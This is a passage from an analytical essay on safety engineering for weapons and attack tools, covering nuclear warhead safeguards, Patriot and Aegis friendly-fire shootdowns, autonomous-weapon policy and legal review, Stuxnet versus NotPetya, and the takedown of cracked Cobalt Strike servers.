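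Designers try to prevent such links by making the subsystems work on different physical principles, operate at different times or sit behind separate barriers. Whether they have succeeded is partly a matter of judgment, as Brewer accepts, and the risk estimate is very sensitive to that judgment. If one overlooked weakness defeated both accident subsystems in one accident out of 10,000, the true risk would be at least a hundred times the limit, however good each subsystem was otherwise.

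The case for a weapon's safety is therefore based on material properties, limited testing, computer models, quality control and expert judgment. Sandia also employs a separate department to look for flaws in that case. The assessors have their own funding and managers, report directly to the laboratory's executives and can challenge any aspect of a design from first drawings to dismantlement. This is a sensible way to handle a claim that nobody can test. The figure "one in a billion" describes how much protection the engineers believe they have built in, not a measured failure rate.

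### Codes and second persons

The unique signal separates a human act from a lightning strike, but it does not by itself show that the person had permission. Use control measures are meant to let a weapon work only for authorized people. A permissive action link is a coded lock that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Missile crews need a launch code from outside the crew. Some weapons can destroy their own critical components if someone tampers with them, though the Department of Defense notes that not every weapon has every feature.

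The two-person rule guards against risks that codes cannot prevent. It requires at least two people who have passed a reliability screening to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. A Sandia report recommended both coded control and a two-person rule in October 1961, according to the National Security Archive (2022). At the time, the United States was placing weapons overseas and preparing to train allied forces to use them.

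Both measures work by restricting who can use the weapon, and they work better here than they would for most products. Companies that sell hacking tools can vet their customers, but a government keeps custody of its warheads, guards them and decides who may touch them. Even so, the risk from insiders is harder to analyze than the risk from fires. Stevens worried that the military's training manuals were so thorough that a rogue technician could learn from them how to defeat the controls. A review of the Polaris A-3 submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch one by tampering with the metal shields around its circuits, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on changes. The Walske criteria concern malfunctions and accidents, and the Pentagon's handbook gives no corresponding probability for deliberate misuse, which is probably wise because a determined person's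 actions are not random failures.

### What "always" costs

Every switch that can prevent an accidental detonation can also stick and prevent an intended one. Safety switches can cause duds in conventional munitions too, but commanders worried more about a dud in a weapon meant to deter a nuclear attack. When Sandia proposed sensing devices for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that another switch would reduce reliability. Sandia's engineers had nicknamed the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

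The need to keep weapons ready ruled out some of the best protection. The Navy long insisted that weapons on ships have a removable part, which the local commander kept until the decision to fire. On submarine missiles, this would have taken too long. Sandia concluded in a 1959 study that keeping weapons ready for use made safety "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

The new design spread slowly. In 1974 Sandia told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed retrofitting or retirement, and showed officials a board of burned components. Some reacted angrily because they took it as criticism of how they had managed the stockpile. By 1990, more than two decades after engineers began work on the design, only half of the stockpile had it. That year the government took one type of missile off its alert bombers because of safety concerns. *Nuclear Warhead Safety*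 (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) says these included the scattering of plutonium and possibly a nuclear explosion.

A nuclear weapon can do harm without a nuclear detonation by scattering plutonium. After a bomber crash at Palomares, Spain, in 1966, US crews removed about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Explosives that are much harder to set off by accident reduce this danger, but they are heavier and bulkier, so some weapons don't use them.

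The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that any organization can satisfy both halves of the rule. He writes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that political leaders asked the military "to do the impossible" (quoted by Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Sagan credits the military with more success than anyone should have expected, and does not blame incompetence. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, also applies normal accident theory to the systems that control alerts and launches. According to this theory, complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another carry some risk of accident that good management cannot remove.

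Sagan also argues that added precautions can backfire, because they make a system more complicated and its operators overconfident. His review *On the Brink*, in The American Scholar, describes how Air Force personnel mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 in August 2007 and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Everyone assumed that someone else had checked the missiles. The aircraft stood on runways for more than 24 hours in total without the special guards that nuclear weapons require, and its pilots did not know what they were carrying.

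Sandia's engineers have a good reply for the weapon itself. Brewer distinguishes independence from redundancy, the use of several similar parts, and recommends using as few safety features as will do the job. Redundancy can make people complacent or lead them to assume that someone else has done a check, but it has no such effect on weaklinks. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan about guards at nuclear plants, Bunn says more broadly that Sagan's case shows a need for careful thought about extra layers, but not that they bring no benefit.

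But the reply does not cover the 2007 flight, when people lost track of the weapons although no safety device had failed. Specialists at a 2012 workshop seem to have made a similar distinction. According to Weaver, they were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads and worried far more about command and control, security threats and cost.

### A valid order given by mistake

Suppose sensors falsely report an attack, and the President orders a launch. The codes are genuine, so the coded locks open. Two crew members confirm the order and send the correct unique signal, and the warhead follows its expected path. Every safeguard has worked, and by the Pentagon's definition the detonation is not a safety failure, because the President directed it.

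The two-person rule does not help either, because it governs access to weapons, and the handbook names the President as the sole authority for using them. Engineers can at least remove one source of false alarms by preventing accidental detonations, which the 1959 Sandia study warned might look like the start of a war.

Weaver suggests redesigning parts of the command system so that they fail safe and produce fewer false positives, without obstructing genuine messages. This is harder than designing a warhead because officials may not agree that waiting is the safe state. A warhead can stay inert for 30 years without harming its owner, but a government that waits during a real attack may lose the forces it meant to use. Sagan proposes keeping fewer weapons ready for immediate launch. In 2013 the United States had more than a thousand ready, and Sagan argued that no nuclear policy under discussion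 required so many. Slower forces would give leaders more time to discover that a warning was false, but the military would lose some of its ability to strike immediately.

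## Air defence and autonomous weapons that hit the wrong target

Air defence crews also face false warnings, on a smaller scale and with far less time to resolve them. A missile can launch on command, fly correctly and destroy its target, yet still kill the wrong people because its crew mistook a friendly aircraft for an attacker. In principle, the hazard can be separated from the weapon's function by target, because a battery that hit only enemies would still do its whole job. The difficulty is distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy ones in time.

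### One minute over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq. The missile killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams. The account below comes from the British inquiry, summarized in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

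Patriot's computer classifies an approaching object partly by its flight path and partly by whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal from a ground unit to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles but could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad because programmers had based them on the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

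The crew queried the track and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had most likely lost power, a fault the cockpit might not display. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted version that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a transponder without power might not have answered in Mode 1 either. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

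The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and attributed the misidentification to the transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The board's broader finding is more useful because a working transponder would have saved this aircraft but left the broad criteria in place for the next aircraft whose transponder failed.

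Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that two batteries had mistaken his jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but the public summary did not explain how. In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy system.

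### Which steps were failures

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures, which happen as parts degrade, from systematic failures, which come from mistakes in specification, design or procedures and recur whenever the same conditions do. The steps that led to the Tornado's loss fit these categories unevenly:

| Step | Did something break? | Category in IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|
| The transponder gives no reply | Yes, probably its power supply | Random hardware failure, unless the design was at fault |
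| The cockpit gives no warning | Probably not | Systematic, a gap in the design |
| The battery lacks Mode 1 codes | No | Systematic, a gap in procedure |
| The computer classifies the jet as a missile | No, it applied its criteria | Systematic, if the criteria count as a mistake |
| The crew fires | No, they followed their rules | None, unless the rules count as a mistake |
| The missile hits the jet | No | None |

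The standard therefore covers most of what went wrong. Two British recommendations are ordinary functional safety measures: every crew should test its identification friend or foe (IFF) system with a controller after take-off, and the cockpit should warn of every type of transponder failure.

The classification is harder to fix. The board wanted much tighter criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have, but these could miss a missile that nobody knew Iraq had. A saw is safe once its blade stops, but holding fire is safe only if the approaching object is friendly. No criteria eliminate both risks, so choosing them means deciding how much risk to friendly aircraft is acceptable in order to protect the battery. A safety integrity level cannot settle that choice, because it measures how reliably the system applies its criteria.

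Carmakers use the term operational design domain for the stated conditions in which a system is designed to behave properly. In 2003, Patriot was operating far outside such a domain. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described Patriot as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In the 30 days the board studied, Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

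The same record looks excellent when measured by sorties and terrible when measured by engagements. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of engagements, which matches two out of eleven, and called that rate unacceptable. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even rare mistakes make up a large share of engagements.

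The Defense Science Board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable. It recommended repairing Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many exercises. It also recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, better data links and more control for operators.

### A captain in control

More operator control did not prevent a similar mistake in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane-lengths behind a second jet. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) reports no deaths or major injuries.

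The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen were firing at the group. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the two jets were labelled "unknown". Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know it had stopped working.

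In both 2003 and 2024, people relied on an identification system without knowing that it had failed. Functional safety engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and their standard response is to build in diagnostics that alert the operator to the failure. The Navy found that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting defects in Aegis, the combat system involved.

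The investigators found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" because the information available to the ship as a whole pointed against firing, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They did not treat the shootdown as a technical fault. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The officer supervising the battle watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report that the ship was firing on friendly jets. In both this case and the Patriot case, the aircraft were friendly jets returning home, although the Patriot crew had followed their rules and the captain had misjudged the evidence.

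Friendly fire remains a problem. It destroyed three US F-15Es over Kuwait during the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to Congressional Research Service data cited in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). On 4 December 2026 an F-16 pilot ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary finding quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The full investigation is still under way.

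### Preventing "unintended engagements"

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Its stated aim is to minimize failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target.

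This definition lets safety engineers work on the choice of target, because it excludes intended harm and leaves a hazard they can treat separately. MIL-STD-882E similarly counts only unintentional harm as a mishap. The directive goes further than that older standard by including harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. But if a commander lawfully accepts a risk to a family living next to the target, their deaths still fall outside the definition.

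The directive's definition of failure also goes beyond broken parts to include human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. By that standard, the misclassification of the Tornado was a failure.

Developers must verify the software and test the whole system under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If machine learning changes how the system behaves, they must test it again. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. This fallback is a safe state in the sense of IEC 61508, and it suits a drone searching for a tank because the drone can usually turn back.

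Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals, but not the separate legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from senior approval, including systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects. The exemption is understandable because an incoming missile leaves no time to consult senior officials, but it covers weapons that do much the same job as Patriot and Aegis. It also depends on the system correctly identifying its target as an object, and the Patriot crew mistakenly believed they were firing at a missile with nobody inside.

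The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI take a similar approach. They call for AI systems to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout their lives. They also call for a way to switch off a system that shows unintended behavior. A target recognizer can have a well-defined use, but it is much less clear what this requirement means for a general-purpose model that a headquarters uses for both planning and intelligence summaries.

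### Lawyers who judge the intended effect

Legal review covers the part that safety engineers leave out. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances.

Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether its normal use would cause suffering beyond what its military purpose requires, whether its users can direct it at a specific military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Each question concerns what happens when the weapon works. A laser built to blind soldiers permanently would fail the review however reliable it was, because a 1995 protocol bans such lasers.

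Military lawyers usually carry out the review, though Sweden uses a delegation that also includes medical and technical experts. The United States never joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. More than 170 states have joined, but surveys over the past two decades have found standing review procedures in only about twenty. Few governments publish their results, and no outside body checks them. These reviews therefore provide weaker assurance than Sandia's independent assessors do, although they consider whether a weapon is lawful, which the assessors do not.

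An Article 36 review also considers only the expected use of a weapon. Reviewers need not foresee every misuse, because almost any weapon can be misused. The rule that attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians does not protect soldiers from their own side. Patriot could therefore have passed a review on 22 March 2003 and still have put the Tornado at risk that night.

To decide whether users can direct an autonomous weapon at a specific target, lawyers need engineers to tell them how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, in which weather and against which background. Lawyers therefore use as evidence test results that count as performance data for other weapons.

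### Whether machines would choose better

Supporters of autonomous targeting argue that people are poor at choosing targets. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could follow the law of war more consistently than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to save themselves. The best evidence for this view may come from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

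The Patriot case partly supports Arkin. The crew fired because they thought a missile was about to hit them, and waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. An uncrewed battery could wait longer, provided the troops it protected could too. On the Gettysburg, a machine that combined all the available information without stress might have held fire when the captain did not.

However, the Patriot computer had already made the wrong classification before any person made a decision, and the crew's mistake was to trust it. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, uses the two Patriot shootdowns to warn that the US military's long experience with automated weapons has not always been positive. Better software would help with this, but showing that it was good enough would be hard. Suppose designers wanted friendly aircraft to make up no more than 1% of Patriot's engagements, in a war with the same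 nine missiles and 41,000 sorties. The system could then make at most one wrongful shootdown in about 450,000 sorties:

41,000 × 11 ≈ 450,000

To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, it would have to pass about 1.35 million sorties without a mistake, as many as were flown in 33 such campaigns. Simulation can supply that many sorties, but only in situations that somebody thought to simulate. The programmers who wrote Patriot's criteria had considered missiles from all over the world, but did not allow for a descending Tornado with a transponder that was not working. An enemy will also look for conditions that the testers missed.

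The legal objection would apply even to a system that identified every target correctly. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage while an enemy column is approaching it and very little an hour after the column has crossed. The judgment depends on the commander's plan and on how one weighs civilian lives against that advantage, and nobody has written a specification that settles such cases in advance.

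Supporters can answer that a commander can make this judgment for the machine beforehand, by confining the weapon to, for example, enemy warships in a stretch of open sea for the next twenty minutes. This is a good answer for very narrow tasks, such as intercepting missiles over the sea. It becomes weaker over larger areas and longer periods, because the commander's judgment goes out of date while the weapon continues to act on it. The safety case for autonomy is therefore strongest for weapons with tight limits on target, place and time, and the evidence does not support extending it to a weapon that searches a city for days.

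### Two more years of talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that also contains the rules on self-destruction for mines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them at the treaty's conference in November 2026.

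They did not succeed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the measures countries suggest in those two years could be legally binding or optional. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement, and campaigners accused Russia and the United States of weakening the text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favourably.

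Until 2028, each government will decide for itself how to test and review these weapons. Activists say armed drones that can strike targets on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet in large numbers.

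## Stuxnet, Cobalt Strike and the limits placed on hacking tools

Software built for attack can also hit the wrong target, and its makers have tried to prevent this in different ways. The makers of Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged an Iranian nuclear plant, wrote limits into the code to try to confine the damage to the intended target. The company that sells Cobalt Strike, a program for testing a network's defences by imitating an intruder, tried to control who used it by choosing its customers.

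### A worm that checked where it was

Stuxnet was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel. According to *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?* (Rovner, 2017), it attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009. It varied the speed of the plant's centrifuges until they failed, and hid this from the engineers.

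The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the attackers could not steer the worm once it was inside. The code itself had to check whether it had reached the right place. *Limiting Viral Spread* (Kaminska, Broeders and Cristiano, 2021) describes two versions. An agent brought in the first after visiting Natanz several times to collect details of its systems. The attackers delivered the second by infecting five contractors that worked at the plant. The contractors had other customers, and the worm eventually reached more than 100,000 computers around the world.

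Stuxnet did no physical damage outside Natanz. The worm released its payload, the part that does the harm, only if it found a particular kind of industrial controller attached to particular equipment running at the speeds that Natanz used. The energy company Chevron found the worm on its systems but suffered no damage. Richard Clarke, a former US counterterrorism chief, said the worm felt as if a "team of Washington lawyers" had written it.

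Stuxnet's payload check resembles a safety function whose safe state is to withhold the payload, except that it protects everyone but the target. The designers also intended a second limit, that the worm would spread only within the plant. That limit failed when they chose to reach the plant through contractors, which was a systematic failure in the sense of IEC 61508. The payload check still worked because it did not depend on where the worm had spread.

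The more than 100,000 infections that caused no physical damage are weak evidence that the check worked, because most of those computers probably controlled no industrial equipment. The relevant number is how many had equipment similar to that at Natanz, which must be far smaller. The infections also left the computers' owners with a program to find and remove. Kaminska and colleagues note that the attackers could probably have deleted it from these machines but chose not to.

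### Two conditions and the intelligence they need

In a 2017 paper that used Stuxnet as an example, the American computer security and policy specialists Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin set two conditions for a discriminate cyber weapon. Attackers must be able to direct it at designated targets, and when they do, it must minimize harmful effects on everything else. Kaminska and colleagues adopt the paper's main conclusion, that cyber weapons are not inherently indiscriminate.

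To meet the first condition, attackers need a description that fits only the target. An internet address is rarely enough. In his critical review of a draft, *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, Aitel (2016) points out that addresses change hands and that several people can share one at once. Stuxnet's designers instead relied on knowing which machines Natanz had and how they ran.

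For the second condition, attackers also need to know what depends on the target. An army's mail server might carry a hospital's messages too. Quietly corrupting those messages looks milder than destroying the server, but it could do more harm, because the hospital's staff may act on false information. If the server were destroyed, they would notice and use the telephone.

Engineers who protect a boiler can inspect it, but attackers have to work out what someone else's network looks like from outside, usually in secret, and its owner may change it the next day. A target check can therefore work as designed and still release the payload in the wrong place because its description of the target was wrong or out of date. A similar error occurred when a Patriot computer classified a Tornado jet as a missile.

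Stuxnet's designers had a selfish reason to be careful. They wanted to keep breaking centrifuges for as long as possible, and damage elsewhere would have attracted investigators. An attacker who does not need secrecy has less reason to gather such precise intelligence.

### NotPetya had no such check

In June 2017 a worm called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Kaminska and colleagues trace the worm to a corrupted update of M.E.Doc, Ukraine's most popular accounting software. Many organizations that file taxes there, including multinational companies, use the program. NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, but its encryption was irreversible. The shipping company Maersk reported losing 49,000 laptops and 3,500 servers.

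NotPetya spread automatically through internal networks and released its payload without checking whose computer it was on, so it failed both of the 2017 conditions. Yet the analysis of its code gives no sign of a malfunction, and the program might have done extremely well on a test of whether it reliably did what its designers had built it to do. The British government, which attributed the attack to Russia, condemned its "indiscriminate design".

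An Article 36 review distinguishes a weapon's nature from how commanders use it. Kaminska and colleagues argue that this distinction does not hold for a worm, because nobody aims it after launch and its design determines whom it hits. They propose that states review the design of every automated operation before launch, even outside armed conflict. The law of war offers little help there, and no state has formally treated NotPetya as a use of force. The proposed rule would be non-binding but would cover both careless and deliberate spread.

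This proposal has the unusual advantage that outsiders could check compliance. Armies keep their weapons test data to themselves, but victims of a worm have copies of it and can take them apart to see whether it had a target check. They may not learn how good the intelligence behind the check was, and they can examine the worm only after the attack.

Rovner is less worried about the wider consequences. With the computer scientist Tyler Moore, he studied how people, companies and governments reacted to Stuxnet and to Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. Most behaved much as before, and internet use kept growing. Their findings are evidence against predictions that such attacks would destroy trust in the internet, but they don't measure the harm to victims. Rovner accepts that NotPetya, then two months old, might change this conclusion.

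### Reuse by other people

A program used in an attack may survive intact on the victim's computers, whereas an artillery shell destroys itself when it works. Bellovin, Landau and Lin warn that other people can then study the program and may reuse its code, borrow a technique, or simply learn that a certain kind of attack is possible.

A safety engineer's list of everything that could go wrong with Stuxnet would include a false match, a bug in the payload and uncontrolled spread. It would omit the possibility that a stranger takes apart a fully working copy and uses what they learn to build something else. A weapon could meet both conditions and still cause harm this way.

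The makers of a cyberweapon can reduce the risk that others will reuse it by making its code hard to read away from the target. Once the weapon has served its purpose, they can also disclose the software flaws it exploited so that potential victims can fix them. States may be reluctant to disclose these flaws because doing so makes them less useful for the next operation.

Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity sold tools for security testing, thought history did not support this fear. In July 2016 he asked whether anyone had built another Stuxnet from the original code, and whether the leak of an Italian spyware company's entire source code had led to anything. In his view, such tools are whole systems rather than pieces of code. He also saw a contradiction between two claims in the draft: that a targeted weapon requires a lot of knowledge about one particular target, and that others might copy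 it.

Events soon weakened the first part of his argument. Within a year, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya had spread worldwide using tools that, according to Rovner, might have been stolen from the US National Security Agency. These cases show that an attack tool can do great damage when others obtain it. Aitel could reply that they do not confirm the exact route the draft described, because stealing a weapon from its developer is different from recovering it after use.

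NotPetya also suggests an answer to the supposed contradiction. Much of the difficult intelligence work goes into limiting a weapon to its target, and an attacker who does not care about bystanders can skip it. The most valuable part to copy is the method of breaking into computers. The target check is easy to leave out, so a copy may be much more dangerous to bystanders than the original.

Aitel is more convincing on definitions and remedies. The draft's definition of a cyber weapon covers both programs that steal data and programs that destroy it, though the two need different limits. A spying program that reaches the wrong hospital invades patients' privacy, but a destructive one may stop their treatment. Aitel also objects to the idea that publishing an attack method could count as proliferation. Security researchers publish methods partly so that others can defend against them, and such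 a rule would discourage that work.

### The same act with and without permission

Organizations often hire security testers to break into their networks and report what they find. Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, helps testers imitate what an intruder would do after getting in. Fortra, a US security company, bought the product in 2020, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

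Laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act prohibit unauthorized access to computers, so a tester needs permission from someone entitled to give it. The contract's scope normally specifies the systems the tester may enter, the methods allowed and the dates. If a retailer hires a tester to examine its own servers and the tester continues into a supplier's, running the same commands there can be a crime, because the retailer cannot authorize access to the supplier's computers.

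Cybersecurity Dive reports that even a company's own security staff can struggle to tell an approved test from an attack. A fixed target check like Stuxnet's would not suit a product that testers use on a different network for each client.

The remaining option is to control who gets the product. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, Fortra vets the security professionals who buy licences and requires them to comply with usage restrictions and export controls. Vetting can keep an honest seller from supplying an obvious criminal, but it does not control what happens to a copy after the sale.

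### Cracked copies

Criminals stole older versions of Cobalt Strike and cracked them, altering them to run without a valid licence. Britain's National Crime Agency reports that unlicensed copies have circulated since the mid-2010s and became a "go-to" tool for intruders. The legal version's training guides and videos helped criminals with little money or skill. The same material is useful to paying customers, so removing it would have made the product worse for them.

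Microsoft linked more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries to ransomware families that used cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Hospitals cancelled procedures and delayed chemotherapy. Groups acting for the governments of Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran also used cracked copies.

A simple calculation shows why vetting alone was unlikely to hold. Suppose a company has 1,000 honest customers, and each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a usable copy to thieves in a given year. If these losses are independent, the chance of at least one is:

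1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Criminals need to steal only one copy of a hacking tool such as Cobalt Strike, because they can duplicate it, whereas a thief who stole a nuclear warhead would have just one. Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, could not cut off people running cracked copies. An AI company that runs its model on its own computers can cut off a customer who passed vetting and then misused the model.

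### Taking down the servers

Fortra therefore began looking for the copies in use. An intruder running Cobalt Strike needs a server to send commands to the infected computers, and defenders can search the internet for such servers. On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organizations use to share information about threats, to disrupt the servers and domain names behind the cracked copies. The three organizations could notify internet providers, who would take the servers offline. Their legal claims included copyright infringement.

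Police in several countries followed in June 2024 with a week of action led by the National Crime Agency. They targeted 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, and 593 were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025, Fortra's *Update Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorized copies observed in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 domain names and redirected their traffic.

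The 593 takedowns amount to 86% of the addresses on the police list, but the list may have left out many others. A single server can also have many addresses. In December 2025 hundreds of internet addresses suddenly appeared to be running Cobalt Strike, and Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* concluded that probably only three or four physical servers were behind them. Fortra's Bob Erdman told Cybersecurity Dive that the domains were generally under US jurisdiction. The number of domains taken down therefore depends partly on how far American courts can reach.

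### What an 80% fall measures

Erdman's account in ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* makes clear that the 80% refers to copies observed on a daily basis. Such a count depends on how many servers criminals start and on how long each one lasts. Suppose they start 20 servers a day and each runs for 50 days. The number running on a typical day is:

20 × 50 = 1,000

If defenders cut the lifetime to 10 days, the number falls to:

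20 × 10 = 200

That is an 80% fall, even though the criminals are starting as many servers as before. Fortra's campaign included faster takedowns, and by 2025 the average time from detection to takedown was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. Fortra did not give the earlier average, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall came from shorter lifetimes. Shorter lifetimes still help, because they give an intruder less time before the connection breaks.

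Spamhaus, an organization that tracks the servers criminals use to control infected computers, publishes independent counts. These include every server it identified during each half-year, so they should depend less on how long each server stays online. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2024) shows a fall from 5,628 Cobalt Strike servers in the second half of 2023 to 3,348 in the first half of 2024. But *Botnet Threat Update Jul* (2025) shows a 12% rise in the six months after the police operation. By the end of 2024 the number was 34% lower than a year before, a much smaller fall than Fortra's 80%.

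The two figures are compatible because Fortra's period began in early 2023, before this Spamhaus series starts, and the organizations count different things. But the comparison is a good reason not to read the 80% as a fall in attacks. Neither organization counted how many intrusions the takedowns prevented or how many victims there would have been without them.

### Where the attackers went

Criminals who lose one tool can pick up another. Sliver and Havoc are rival programs for security testing that anyone can download for free, so no seller vets their users. Later counts, in Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jul* for the end of 2025 and Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026), extend the series:

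| Half-year | Cobalt Strike servers | Sliver servers | Havoc servers | All control servers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 5,628 | 800 | 140 | 15,226 |
| January to June 2024 | 3,348 | 665 | 163 | 14,248 |
| July to December 2024 | 3,737 | 495 | 192 | 13,720 |
| January to June 2025 | 4,107 | 1,177 | 458 | 17,258 |
| July to December 2025 | 3,451 | 1,904 | 515 | 21,425 |
| January to June 2026 | 1,110 | 3,008 | 357 | 14,952 |

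The number of Cobalt Strike servers in this series did not fall by 80% until the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the total for the three tools fell by 32%, from 6,568 to 4,475. This pattern suggests that some attackers switched tools, though switching among these three cannot explain the whole decline. In the first half of 2026, Cobalt Strike lost 2,341 servers while Sliver gained only 1,104.

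Spamhaus leaves open whether takedowns, a change of tactics or both caused the latest fall. Part of it could have other explanations. If the Spamhaus count included the burst of addresses that Censys found in December 2025, the burst would have inflated the figure for the previous half-year. The number of new control servers of all kinds at the Chinese hosting companies Alibaba and Tencent also fell by more than 60% in early 2026, so changes at a few hosts may have affected the figures for Cobalt Strike.

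Bridewell's *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) found more servers during 2024 for two of Cobalt Strike's rivals, Sliver and the commercial testing tool Brute Ratel, but Spamhaus recorded a fall for Sliver that year. Criminals had been sharing a cracked version of Brute Ratel since 2022, so Fortra, which sells Cobalt Strike, was not the only seller with a pirated tool.

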